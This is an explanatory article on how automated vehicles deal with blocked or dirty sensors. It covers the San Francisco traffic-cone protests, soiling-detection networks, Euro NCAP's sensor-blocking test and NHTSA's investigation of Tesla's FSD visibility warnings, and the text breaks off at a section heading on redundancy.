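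A driver can wipe mud off a lens. Simple maintenance could control the road dirt that slowly builds up on a lidar cover, according to *Benchmarking LiDAR Sensors for Development and Evaluation of Automotive Perception* (2020). Son, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Analysis of Various Blockage Performance for LiDAR Sensor Cleaning Evaluation*, argue that a vehicle at level 4 or above needs to clean its own sensors while driving, since it can't count on a driver to do it. Cleaning doesn't remove scratches, which last until someone replaces the cover, and it doesn't help when a parked van blocks the sensor's view.

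### Bicycle racks, sliding snow and trailers

A rear bicycle rack is on-vehicle occlusion, but a camera can see between the bars. Gu and colleagues use the same equation for dirt and for thin obstructions such as fences and window shutters. If the lens opening is wide enough for some light to get past the bars, they can recover the background from two or three photographs taken with different openings. That would be hard with a small vehicle camera. A bicycle tube 30 mm wide, half a metre from a camera with a 4 mm opening, completely blocks a strip about 3 degrees wide. Twenty metres behind the car, the strip is about a metre wide, enough to hide a motorcyclist. The blockage lasts for the whole trip, although the owner can remove the rack in a few minutes.

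Snow on a car's roof may block no sensors until the car brakes, when it can slide forward over the windscreen and cover a camera behind the glass, and perhaps other sensors on the way down. This is on-vehicle occlusion, but it happens as suddenly as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and at a moment when the car may badly need its sensors. If the snow slides off onto the road, it becomes part of the road scene.

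Spray from a truck ahead counts as reduced visibility while it's in the air, but it can also produce lidar echoes. *Data Augmentation of Automotive LIDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Situations* shows a real spray cloud whose lidar points formed an L, much like the outline of a vehicle. A car might brake for such a cloud, and software that filters out the false points might also delete points from a real vehicle. Some of the spray lands on the following car's sensors, where it counts as soiling and can remain after the truck is gone.

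A trailer travels with the vehicle, so it counts as an on-vehicle obstruction, but it moves relative to the sensors. On a straight road it hides the area directly behind the towing vehicle. In a left turn it swings into the view along the left side, where a cyclist may be riding, and uncovers some of the area on the right. Software can calculate which area is hidden at each moment from the trailer's angle, its length and the positions of the sensors.

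The vehicle's own bonnet is easier to deal with. It permanently hides the road just in front of the bumper from a camera behind the windscreen, but the hidden area never changes, so designers can measure it once and add a lower sensor to cover it. They can't plan for an object placed on top of the bonnet in the same way, because they don't know its size or position in advance.

### The traffic cones of San Francisco

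In July 2023, activists in San Francisco began placing traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars run by Waymo and its rival Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors. The cars then would not move. The group, Safe Street Rebel, published a video encouraging others to join its "Week of Cone". Taylor (2023) reported in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* that the campaign came before a hearing on 13 July, at which California's utilities regulator was due to consider letting both companies operate around the clock.

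KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes one of these protests. Two masked people ran up to a driverless car and set a cone on its bonnet. The car's side lights flashed orange and it stayed where it was, as the activists expected it to do until someone removed the cone. The regulator approved the expansion in August by three votes to one.

Reports differed on why the cars stopped. Electrek's *How an orange cone has become the symbol of opposition* (2023) said that the protesters were placing cones over the sensors. Hackaday (2023) also said the cone was in the way of sensors and cameras, but noted that various conditions can make such cars "fail safe" and stop in the road. The activists themselves only suspected that the cone partly blocked the lidar on the roof, according to *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* (2023) by the security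 writer Bruce Schneier. A press report he quotes says they got the idea by chance, after seeing an apparently disabled car with a cone on its bonnet.

Others thought the cars were stopping by design. In a comment on Schneier's post, a reader signing as Brad Templeton argued that the companies had designed their early vehicles to be extremely cautious and to stop if anything was wrong. In Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (January 2023), published before the protests, Cruise said its cars sometimes "enter a fail state" and pause when unsure of the safest path. Waymo said its vehicles also stopped for safety reasons, though neither company was talking about cones.

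When the protests began, the companies objected to them without explaining the stops. Waymo said the activists misunderstood how its vehicles operate and described the protests as vandalism. Cruise said that intentionally obstructing its vehicles risked congestion, and told Taylor that the protests had little effect on its fleet. SFist (2023) pointed out that neither company confirmed or denied in its statement that a cone could stop a car. For the report that KQED carried, neither company answered questions about what caused the stops.

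A cone is unlikely to have blinded the cars. A cone with a base 35 cm wide, 2 metres in front of a roof lidar, covers about 10 degrees of its horizontal view at the base and less towards the tip, and sensors elsewhere on the vehicle would have had a different view past it. But the two explanations are compatible, since a partly blocked lidar may have triggered a deliberate stop. The software may also have treated the cone as an obstacle that would stay directly ahead however far the car drove. The flashing lights show that the car's computer was responding to something, but not which of these it was responding to.

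A deliberate stop was a reasonable response. A human driver with a cone on the bonnet would also stop, then get out and remove it. An empty robotaxi had to wait for help, and The Truth About Cars' *SF Residents Disable Autonomous Vehicles With Traffic Cones* said that the company would have to send a technician. This made the cone harder for the car to deal with than a parked van, which it could have tried to drive round.

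It is unclear whether newer vehicles would behave differently. Cruise's cars are no longer in service. Officials suspended the company's licence in October 2023 after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian 20 feet (Fortune, 2024), and General Motors later gave up the robotaxi business. Waymo's cars still stop for cones on the road. In *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, Tangermann (2026) describes a man in Denver who pulls up in front of Waymo vehicles and places cones around them. The vehicles stay where they are because they are programmed not to enter areas marked by cones. Tangermann also writes that the man is obstructing their cameras, but a car can only respond to a cone that its sensors have detected. The Denver incidents therefore don't show what a current Waymo would do with a cone on its bonnet.

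## How a vehicle can tell that a sensor is blocked

A clean camera facing an empty road and a camera covered in mud can both lead to the output "no objects detected". The vehicle should keep going if the road is empty but slow down if the camera is covered, so the software needs other evidence to tell them apart. The function that detects when a system's own sensing has become worse is called degradation detection. Software can't recover what is behind opaque mud, but it can often detect the mud itself because it leaves traces in the recording.

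A long run without detections is only weak evidence of a blockage when traffic is light. Suppose a working sensor on a busy street detects a new object once a second on average, at random intervals. The chance that it detects nothing new for five seconds is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. On a quiet motorway with one new object a minute, that chance is 92%. If one sensor in 1,000 is blocked, five seconds without a detection on the busy street raise the probability of a blockage from 0.1% to 13%, and ten seconds raise it to 96%. On the motorway, the probability is still about 0.1% after ten seconds. A vehicle on a quiet road therefore needs checks that work without other traffic.

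### Networks that find dirt in the image

A vehicle can detect a blocked camera using a neural network trained to recognise dirt in images. Uřičář and colleagues did this in 2019 with SoilingNet, using 76,448 images from cameras on all four sides of a car. People outlined the dirt in each image and labelled it opaque or transparent. The network divides an image into tiles of 64 by 64 pixels and estimates which kinds of dirt each tile contains. To save computing power, it shares its early layers with the network that detects objects.

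SoilingNet flagged about 99% of the soiled tiles (its recall). Its precision, the share of flagged tiles that were soiled, ranged from 59% for the front camera to 71% for the right-hand one. Some of the false alarms came from motion blur, which looks like transparent dirt.

Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020), in *TiledSoilingNet*, addressed a weakness in giving each tile a single label. A tile might score 47% for clean, 35% for opaque and 18% for the two partly transparent classes. Taking the highest score would label it clean, and the car would not wash the lens. Their network instead estimates how much of the tile each class covers, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. They trained and tested it on 105,987 images, and also published results for single labels:

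| Actual condition of tile | Labelled clean | Labelled transparent | Labelled semi-transparent | Labelled opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Transparent | 1% | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Semi-transparent | 1% | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Opaque | 1% | 2% | 9% | 89% |

The network often confused one kind of dirt with another, as did the people labelling the images, but it labelled only about 1% of dirty tiles as clean. It also mistook clouds and sun glare for opaque dirt. Mistaking glare for dirt may do little harm, since a saturated pixel holds no more information about the street than a muddy one. NVIDIA's ClearSightNet network, which Bajpayee describes in *DRIVE Labs*, deliberately puts saturated pixels in the same class as mud and snow. It has a separate class for areas that rain, droplets or fog only partly obscure, and it outputs the percentage of the image affected.

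Images from dirty cameras are hard to collect. For *Let's Get Dirty* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2019), drivers had to smear dirt on the lenses, drive around and then repeat the process. As in the SoilingNet work, the researchers also used software to add artificial dirt to clean images. Adding 8,000 of these to 8,000 images with real dirt raised a detector's accuracy on real dirt from 74% to 92%. Training on artificial dirt alone worked much less well.

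By 2025 researchers were using standard segmentation networks, which label every pixel instead of every tile. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) compared nine of them on the 5,000 images that Valeo has made public. The best reached 94.0% accuracy, against 87.4% for TiledSoilingNet, but they caution that the figures aren't directly comparable because Valeo tested on its full collection. They also took TiledSoilingNet's tiles to be 4 by 4 pixels, whereas Das and colleagues appear to have divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid. Das and colleagues' results cover about 187,000 tiles, which would amount to only three images of the size used for SoilingNet if each tile were 4 by 4 pixels.

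The public images come in runs of seven or eight frames of the same scene. The original split put frames from the same run into both the training and the test set, so a network could score well by memorizing scenes. Beránek and colleagues made a new split to prevent this. They also found faulty, ambiguous or inconsistent labels on roughly half the images, which makes small differences in accuracy hard to interpret.

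In *VALISENS* (2025), a classifier uses raw camera images to identify faults such as dirt, ice, fogging and a defective imager, and can pass the result to the sensor-fusion software. In the project's road tests, an object detector's mean average precision was 0.65 with a clear lens, 0.54 with a broken lens and 0.28 with a leaf over part of the lens.

In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out that most diagnostic software is trained on data dominated by bad weather, with few examples of faulty hardware or software. They published a tool that adds 94 kinds of artificial fault to camera, lidar and radar recordings. It labels each frame with the fault and its severity, so researchers can measure how many frames pass before a detector reacts.

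### Parts of the image that stay the same

When a car is moving, software can detect dirt on a camera without having to recognize it by its appearance. Dried mud stays in place in the image while the scenery moves past, so the software can record how much each pixel's brightness varies over several seconds of driving and flag areas that hardly change.

The car's bonnet also stays in one place in the image, but designers can mark its position in advance. Clear sky and smooth tarmac are more difficult, because they can look almost the same from one frame to the next. The software may have to wait for a bridge, a shadow or a bend before it can distinguish sky from a pale film on the lens. The check can also miss running water, because the water moves across the glass. It can't work while the car is parked, so it won't detect frost that formed overnight until the car has driven some distance.

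### Echoes from the lidar's own window

A lidar can detect dirt on its window by the light the dirt reflects. If the window is 3 centimetres from the laser, its echo returns after 0.2 nanoseconds, compared with about 270 nanoseconds for an object 40 metres away. Lidar pulses typically last a few nanoseconds, so the window's echo overlaps with the outgoing pulse and can't be used to measure distance, but the lidar can still measure the echo's strength. A clean window reflects a small, known amount of light, so a much stronger reflection in one direction suggests that something is stuck to the glass there.

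Dark, wet mud may reflect too little light for the lidar to detect it, so software can also check for missing echoes from the road. Unlike open sky, the road normally returns some echoes. A pulse that leaves a lidar 2 metres above the ground at 5 degrees below the horizontal should hit the road about 23 metres away. If downward pulses across a range of directions return nothing, the sensor is probably blocked.

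A wet road can also cause missing echoes by reflecting the pulses forwards, away from the lidar. Possenti and colleagues list wet and frozen roads, fog, rain and light-absorbing surfaces among the conditions that disturb lidar. Missing road echoes and a bright reflection from the lidar's window are together much stronger evidence of a blockage than either sign alone.

### Disagreement between sensors

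A vehicle can compare the readings of sensors whose fields of view overlap. If the radar tracks a car 50 metres ahead for a full second and the camera never detects it, one of them is wrong. The radar may have picked up a ghost, a false target created when radio waves bounce off several surfaces. If a lidar also detects the car, the fault is probably in the camera.

Possenti and colleagues describe a method that treats radar as a fault-free reference for finding faults in cameras and lidar. This assumption is reasonable for a dirty lens in fog, but wet snow on the radar would make the reference unreliable. Comparing sensors also works only when there is something to detect. On an empty road, a working camera and a blocked radar both detect no vehicles, so they appear to agree. A stored map can help by showing fixed objects, such as signs and buildings, that a working sensor should detect.

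Possenti and colleagues note that sensor fusion software can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying which one is faulty. A vehicle may drive well for an hour on lidar and radar while mud covers its camera, then have too little sensor data to drive safely when the lidar also fails. To detect the blocked camera before then, the software has to compare the sensors' separate outputs as well as combine them.

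### The self-check in Regulation 157

The most direct check is to confirm that a sensor can still do its job. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets requirements for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the vehicle at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and have a barrier between opposing traffic. Paragraph 5.1.6 requires the system to check itself for failures and confirm its performance "at all times". One example it gives is confirming that, after the vehicle starts, the system has detected at least one object at or beyond the forward detection range that the manufacturer must declare.

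If the declared range is 90 metres and the system detects a truck at 95, it could detect a large vehicle at that distance, in that direction, at that moment. The system can't get this evidence on an empty road or when all its sensors are fully blocked. But if only the radar detected the truck, the camera might still be covered in mud. The detection also becomes less relevant as the trip continues, because a splash could block a sensor ten minutes later.

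The regulation requires the system to check its detection range continuously but leaves the method to the manufacturer. Under paragraph 7.1.5, the system must also detect and compensate for environmental conditions that shorten the range, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver.

### Missed blockages and false alarms

Every check needs a threshold, and a lower one catches more blockages but raises more false alarms. A missed blockage leaves the vehicle driving with an undetected blind zone. A false alarm in a driver-assistance system may only switch off the cruise control, while in a robotaxi it could cause an unnecessary stop in traffic. Where detection triggers cleaning, false alarms also waste washer water.

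Test scores can make the trade-off between catching dirt and raising false alarms look better than it is on the road, where dirt is much less common. In the results of Das and colleagues, a third of the tiles were dirty, and the network wrongly flagged 9% of the clean ones. If only 10 in 1,000 tiles were dirty on an ordinary drive, the network would flag all or nearly all of those 10, plus about 89 clean ones, so about nine in ten alarms would be false.

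Drivers who get many false alarms may start to ignore them or turn the system off. McNamara (2026), in *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped*, reports a similar complaint from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe. The complaint is about driver assistance in general, but a camera warning that appears whenever it is cloudy would add to the annoyance.

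Software can reduce false alarms by reporting a blockage only after detecting one in several consecutive frames. If each frame had an independent 9% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three in a row would be only 0.07%. But a cloud or a patch of glare lasts for many frames, so the same mistake repeats and the real improvement is smaller. Collecting three frames also takes 0.3 seconds at ten frames a second.

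### What a delay costs at 100 km/h

At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), Regulation 157 requires a forward detection range of at least 90 metres, based on braking at 5 m/s². The braking distance is v²/2a = 27.8²/(2 × 5), or about 77 metres. The vehicle covers the remaining 13 metres in just under half a second.

Suppose mud covers every forward sensor when a stationary car is 90 metres ahead, just before the system would have picked it up. If the system detects the blockage and brakes within about half a second, the vehicle stops in time. If it takes two seconds, the vehicle has 34 metres left to brake and hits the car at about 74 km/h. After three seconds, it has 7 metres left and hits the car at about 96 km/h. Harder braking would lower these speeds but would not make up for a delay of several seconds.

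Most of the delay comes from gathering enough evidence to be confident that the sensor is blocked, and very little comes from computing. According to Bajpayee, ClearSightNet takes at most about 1.3 milliseconds per frame on NVIDIA's in-car computer, and a car at 100 km/h moves less than 4 centimetres in that time. With a driver-assistance system, the driver may notice the stationary car and brake, but a late warning leaves less time to do so. Late warnings are an issue in the US investigation of Tesla.

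### Euro NCAP's blocking test

Euro NCAP tests whether driver-assistance systems detect a blocked sensor, using its *Sensor Blocking Method* (2025), which has applied since January 2026. To block the forward radar, testers cover the bodywork in front of it with a sheet of absorbing foam, 200 by 200 mm and 10 mm thick. The foam weakens the signal by about 50 decibels on the round trip, leaving one part in 100,000. A radar echo from a small target weakens with the fourth power of distance, so the foam cuts the maximum range by a factor of about 18. A car that the radar could normally detect at 200 metres would have to be within about 11 metres to be detected.

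For a camera behind the windscreen, testers fix dark, opaque material to the outside of the glass, covering either the whole view or half of it. With a stereo camera, they cover one of the two lenses for the half-view test. When the car is moving, the sensor has to go from clear to blocked within two seconds, and some test laboratories use a motorised device to do this.

The July version of Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) contains the pass criteria. The tests are worth 25 of the 100 points for "Safety Backup", divided equally among the sensors. Assisted-driving grades are separate from a car's star rating.

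| When testers cover the sensor | What earns the main points | Main points | Extra points for a visual warning within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the car starts | The system can't be engaged after a 2-minute drive | 8 | 2 |
| While the car is moving with assistance off | The system can't be engaged 2 minutes later | 4 | 1 |
| While the car is moving with assistance on | The system switches off within 2 minutes | 8 | 2 |

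A manufacturer can instead declare that blocking a sensor does not reduce performance. The laboratory then covers the sensor and repeats a braking or steering test at the highest speed at which the car had passed. If the car passes again, it earns 20 points for that sensor, plus 5 if it alerts the driver to the blockage by the start of the next drive. A car with enough redundancy can therefore keep its assistance running without losing points.

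Published results from 2024 and 2025, under earlier versions of the protocol, varied widely. Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model S Autopilot* (2025) gave the car all 25 points and reported that it warned in time and prevented activation when a sensor was blocked. Euro NCAP's *Volvo EX30 Pilot Assist* (2025) made the same comment but gave the car only 16.7 points. It listed one camera result, for a blockage while driving with assistance off, as "Unknown (no OEM data)", meaning that the manufacturer had supplied no data.

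The BYD Atto 3 warned of a blocked radar or camera but left its driver assistance on. Auto Express reported that the car was rated "Weak" for system failure. According to Euro NCAP's *BYD improves Assisted Driving system* (2025), it scored 35% for Safety Backup in October 2024 and became the first car to receive a "Not Recommended" grade. The Safety Backup score also covers collision avoidance and the response to an unresponsive driver, so it is a poor guide to how a car handles blocked sensors.

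### Slow dirt and side sensors

Testers cover a sensor within two seconds, but road dirt can build up over hours. A sudden change is easier to detect because software can compare the image with one from a moment earlier. With gradual soiling, each frame looks almost the same as the last. The foam used in the test is also an extreme case. A film that lets half of a radar's signal through each way weakens the echo by only 6 decibels and shortens the range by about 30%, so a system could pass the foam test but fail to detect the film.

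The protocol calls for testing every sensor the assistance system uses, but it specifies blocking materials only for the forward radar and the windscreen camera, not for a lidar or for the corner radars and side cameras that monitor neighbouring lanes. The blocking method also does not imitate water drops, ice or glare.

The two-minute limit is generous. Testers cover the sensor at 30 km/h or less, and a car travels a kilometre in two minutes at 30 km/h, or 3.3 kilometres at 100 km/h. A car that reacts in one second earns the same points as one that takes 119 seconds. The limit relies on an attentive driver, so a full score doesn't show that the same check would be fast enough for a driverless vehicle. The blocking test also doesn't count false alarms on clean sensors, though a system that switched off too readily would do poorly in Euro NCAP's other driving tests.

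## Warning the driver in time: the US investigation of Tesla's camera-only system

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver is supposed to watch the road. It relies on cameras alone. Since October 2024 the US regulator NHTSA has been investigating whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust has degraded its view, and whether it warns the driver soon enough.

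### From cameras and radar to cameras alone

Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with a forward radar. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Tesla dropped the radar in May 2021 and the ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound, in 2022. NHTSA says the change began in mid-2021. Tesla called the new approach Tesla Vision. It developed a degradation detection system for Tesla Vision and sent the system to new and existing cars as a software update.

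Without radar, the driver became the main backup for the cameras in fog or glare. Drivers can see fog but can't tell from it how well the software is working, so they rely heavily on the car's warning.

Elon Musk defended the change in private messages that Electrek published. He agreed that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar made the combined data noisier. Electrek disputes his claim that no suitable radar was available. It also reports that Tesla engineers tried to talk Musk out of the decision, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

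### A death in Arizona and the first evaluation

According to Green Car Reports, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, on 28 November 2023. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and Tesla reported this one seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day it began developing an update to its degradation detection system. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* presents the two events as cause and effect. The dates alone don't prove that, although NHTSA does refer to updates Tesla made in response to known crashes.

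Three more crashes followed in the first half of 2024. Notebookcheck lists two collisions between a Model 3 and another car, in Nipton, California, and Red Mills, Virginia, and a Model 3 crash in Collinsville, Ohio, that caused a minor injury. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, based on all four crashes and covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. In each crash, the car had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility.

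At that stage NHTSA described the problem broadly, as a failure of the system's "engineering controls" to react appropriately to reduced visibility. That could mean missing an object, failing to slow down or failing to warn. In its first set of questions, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA also raised the concern that drivers might not realise they were responsible for choosing the conditions in which to use FSD. It asked how many visibility alerts each car had produced, and how long before the crash the last one came.

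### Nine crashes and a narrower allegation

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and was examining six more recent incidents that might be related. According to Electrek, an engineering analysis has historically been the last step before NHTSA closes a case or presses for a recall.

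The alleged defect is now that FSD's degradation detection system fails, in reduced roadway visibility, "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". These are separate tasks, since a system could detect that its cameras are degraded without warning the driver. A camera-only car could avoid the defect without being able to see through fog, by recognising the fog and warning the driver early.

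NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD either did not detect the degraded state or warned too late for the driver to react, and it lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA doesn't say how many additional crashes there were or how many of them it included in the nine.

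Driver assistance that loses track of the vehicle ahead can be worse than no assistance. A car that has slowed to follow another normally speeds up again when the lane clears. If the system stops detecting a lead vehicle that is still there, it may accelerate towards it. NHTSA doesn't report that this happened in the crashes, but the risk is one reason why an early warning matters.

Tesla analysed the nine crashes and concluded that its update to degradation detection "may have affected" three of them if it had been installed at the time. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented them. NHTSA's summary gives no reasons for the other six, so it's unclear whether the updated system would still have missed the glare or fog, or would have detected it too late to help. NHTSA is concerned about both the original system and the updated one.

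The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate would also require the number of miles driven. NHTSA has since asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those totals won't show how many miles were driven in fog or towards a low sun. A fair comparison with human drivers, or with cars that have radar, would need that figure.

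### How far the findings apply to a covered lens

The nine crashes involved reduced visibility, and NHTSA attributes none of them to mud, ice or anything else on a lens. The agency defines reduced visibility conditions as circumstances, such as airborne obscurants or light sources, "that the vehicle cannot clear" and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. This excludes some ordinary rain and darkness, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. Mud that a car can't wash off might fit the literal wording, but NHTSA's examples are all glare, fog or airborne dust.

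Electrek argues that condensation inside a camera's housing is exactly the type of degraded state under investigation. Condensation could impair FSD without the driver knowing, but NHTSA hasn't named it as a cause of any of the crashes. Blockages on the car do come up in NHTSA's request for details of a December 2024 software update, for which Tesla had announced better camera cleaning and handling of occlusions.

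The finding about late warnings applies to a muddy lens as much as to fog, because the driver needs time to take over in both cases. How often FSD missed degraded visibility in these crashes is a weaker guide to how often it would miss mud. It might detect mud more reliably because mud, unlike fog, stays in one place in the image, or less reliably if Tesla trained it on few muddy lenses.

It is also unclear whether the images lacked the information needed to avoid the crashes. Glare may have saturated every pixel in which the lead vehicle would have appeared, or it may have left a faint outline that a better detector could have found. NHTSA hasn't specified in its public summaries which happened in any of the crashes. Tesla's photon-count processing could have helped only where an outline remained. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess, crash by crash, whether that processing would have improved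 detection.

### "Radar Saves Us"

The question about photon counts is one of 24 requests in NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026. Request 4 concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA writes that the document appears "particularly relevant" to design changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The agency asks for emails, meeting notes and other communications about why Tesla wrote the document, along with the supporting technical reports and test records. It also asks Tesla to explain how the document relates to any design changes affecting the alleged defect.

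The document is not public. Electrek admitted that it did not know the contents, but wrote that the document "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar catches situations cameras miss. An engineer could give the same title to a test report, a proposal or a critique of someone else's argument. NHTSA's description is better evidence than the title, but it doesn't address whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

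Tesla's answers to other requests could be more useful for comparing cars with and without radar. NHTSA asks what part each sensor played in every version of FSD's detection strategy from 2020 to 2026, a period during which Tesla removed the radar. It also asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and how accurately it measures their relative speed. If Tesla has these figures for both sets of sensors, they would show how much detection range the cars lost in fog without radar.

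NHTSA also asks for validation work from before and after the 2021 change, particularly in reduced visibility. It asks Tesla to define "regressions", a measure that appears often in the company's internal performance documents. In software development, a regression is usually something a new version does worse than an earlier one, but Tesla may define the term differently.

### From loss of sight to disengagement

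For each condition that makes FSD hand control back to the driver, NHTSA asks Tesla for four intervals:

| Interval | Effect of a long interval |
|---|---|
| From when the obscurity comes into view until FSD recognises it | FSD drives on with degraded images and no sign of a problem |
| From recognition until FSD decides to stay engaged or disengage | FSD has detected the problem but has not settled on a response |
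| From first detection until an alert | The driver doesn't know what the software has detected |
| From the alert until disengagement | The driver has longer to take over, but FSD keeps driving with degraded cameras |

The agency also wants to know whether the car brakes, slows down or steers at or before disengagement, and which conditions FSD can't recognise. The system has no basis for a visibility warning in those conditions, however quickly its other parts work.

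Suppose FSD is driving a Tesla at 100 km/h towards a stationary car that glare hides from the cameras. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to an alert and then brakes at 5 m/s². The Tesla covers 42 metres during the reaction and 77 metres while braking, so the alert has to come at least 119 metres before the stationary car, or 4.3 seconds away at 100 km/h. If the glare began six seconds before the Tesla would reach the stationary car at that speed, FSD would have 1.7 seconds to recognise the glare and alert the driver.

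An alert two seconds before the obstacle would leave only 14 metres for braking, and the car would hit it at about 91 km/h. Harder braking, at 8 m/s², would reduce the impact speed only to about 84 km/h. A driver who is looking at a phone will probably take longer than 1.5 seconds to react. An attentive driver may not need the alert, but glare that blinds a camera can also dazzle a person.

NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before the crash began. The count therefore includes crashes in which FSD disengaged two seconds before impact. The 2024 request used a 30-second window.

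### A yellow alert without a chime

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the change, and for any tests of how it affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. Without a chime, drivers will notice the alert only if they look at the screen, when they should be watching the road as they drive into fog.

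Tesla may have made the change to avoid bothering drivers with false alarms. NHTSA also asks about every update Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause. For each update, the agency requests the numbers of correct, false and missed detections and a description of any trade-offs.

NHTSA requests similar counts for two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asks how many of their training examples show fog, glare or airborne dust, and whether Tesla changed any thresholds because of photon counting. With these answers, the agency could tell whether alerts came late because there were too few training examples or because Tesla set the thresholds too high.

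What drivers expect of FSD affects how they respond to an alert. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. One Tesla post reads "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another statement, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", replying to a video post that said it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes these statements has less reason to take over in fog before an alert appears.

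### Tesla's response and the state of the case

Tesla states in a website footnote that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, which leaves responsibility with the driver. According to NHTSA, Tesla's public position is that direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare, but the July letter treats this as an open question. Musk has said that cameras alone are safer than cameras combined with the radar that was available.

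Tesla had until 12 August to answer the July letter. On 5 August it asked for six more weeks on eight of the requests, saying it needed the time to locate and compile the material. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. The eight include the requests about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, the individual crashes and the reduction of false detections. The requests about time intervals, detection distances and the yellow alert kept the August date. Tesla had also obtained a partial extension in the first phase, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE24031-01* (2024). Failing to respond fully can bring a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

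As of early December 2026, Tesla's answers do not appear to be public, and it is unclear whether the company met the September deadline. There is no sign that NHTSA has closed the case or that Tesla has issued a recall over the alleged defect. Electrek reports that NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027.

A recall could be limited to software. NHTSA asked Tesla whether it intends to file a recall for each relevant change it has made, including software changes, and asked for its technical or legal grounds if it does not. A software recall could make FSD warn the driver earlier, restore the chime or slow the car in fog, but it couldn't add radar to a car built without it.

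## Redundant sensors: what a second view adds, and when both fail

When glare blinds a Tesla's cameras, the driver is the only backup. A vehicle with other kinds of sensor may still be able to measure the road ahead. Redundancy means having more than one independent way to obtain the same necessary information. A second sensor provides redundancy only if it can supply that information and the mud, ice or glare that stopped the first sensor has not stopped it too.

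### Duplicates, other positions and other modalities

"Redundancy" can refer to three arrangements. The simplest is a duplicate, such as two identical cameras side by side. If one has a loose cable or a dead imager, the other still works. A small splash may also hit only one lens. But a parked van hides almost the same area from both cameras, and a low sun shines into both.

Engineers can also mount a second camera elsewhere on the vehicle, with an overlapping field of view. If mud covers the camera on the left corner, the one on the right corner stays clear. The different angle may also reveal part of the area behind a van, but fog still weakens both images.

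The vehicle can also use a different kind of sensor, such as lidar, which works in the dark, or radar, which works through fog. But when a camera is mounted just below a lidar, a van hides the same area from both, and wet snow can cover both.

| Obstruction | Duplicate beside the first sensor | Same kind of sensor elsewhere | Different modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clod of mud on one camera | Helps if the clod is small | Helps | Helps |
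| Low sun ahead | No help | Little help if it faces the same way | Lidar and radar help |
| Dense fog | No help | No help | Radar helps |
| Parked van | No help | Helps at the edges of the hidden area | Little help from the same position |
| Freezing spray over the whole front | No help | Helps only if the spray misses it | Helps only if it still works through the ice |

A second sensor must also cover the same space well enough to drive on. United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, links a system's top speed to its forward detection range. Its table requires 46 metres for speeds up to 60 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. If mud covers a long-range camera and the remaining sensors reliably detect vehicles only up to 50 metres away, they could support about 70 km/h by that table, but they couldn't replace the camera at 130 km/h.

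Short-range sensors can still help with other tasks. Waymo places short-range lidars so that their view overlaps with that of its cameras, and says the lidars' centimetre-scale accuracy matters near pedestrians, cyclists and opening car doors.

Some information comes from only one type of sensor. A lidar can measure the position of a traffic light to within centimetres but can't detect whether it is red or green. If mud covers the only camera facing the light, four working lidars can't replace it, so the vehicle needs a second camera for redundancy.

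### How often both sensors fail

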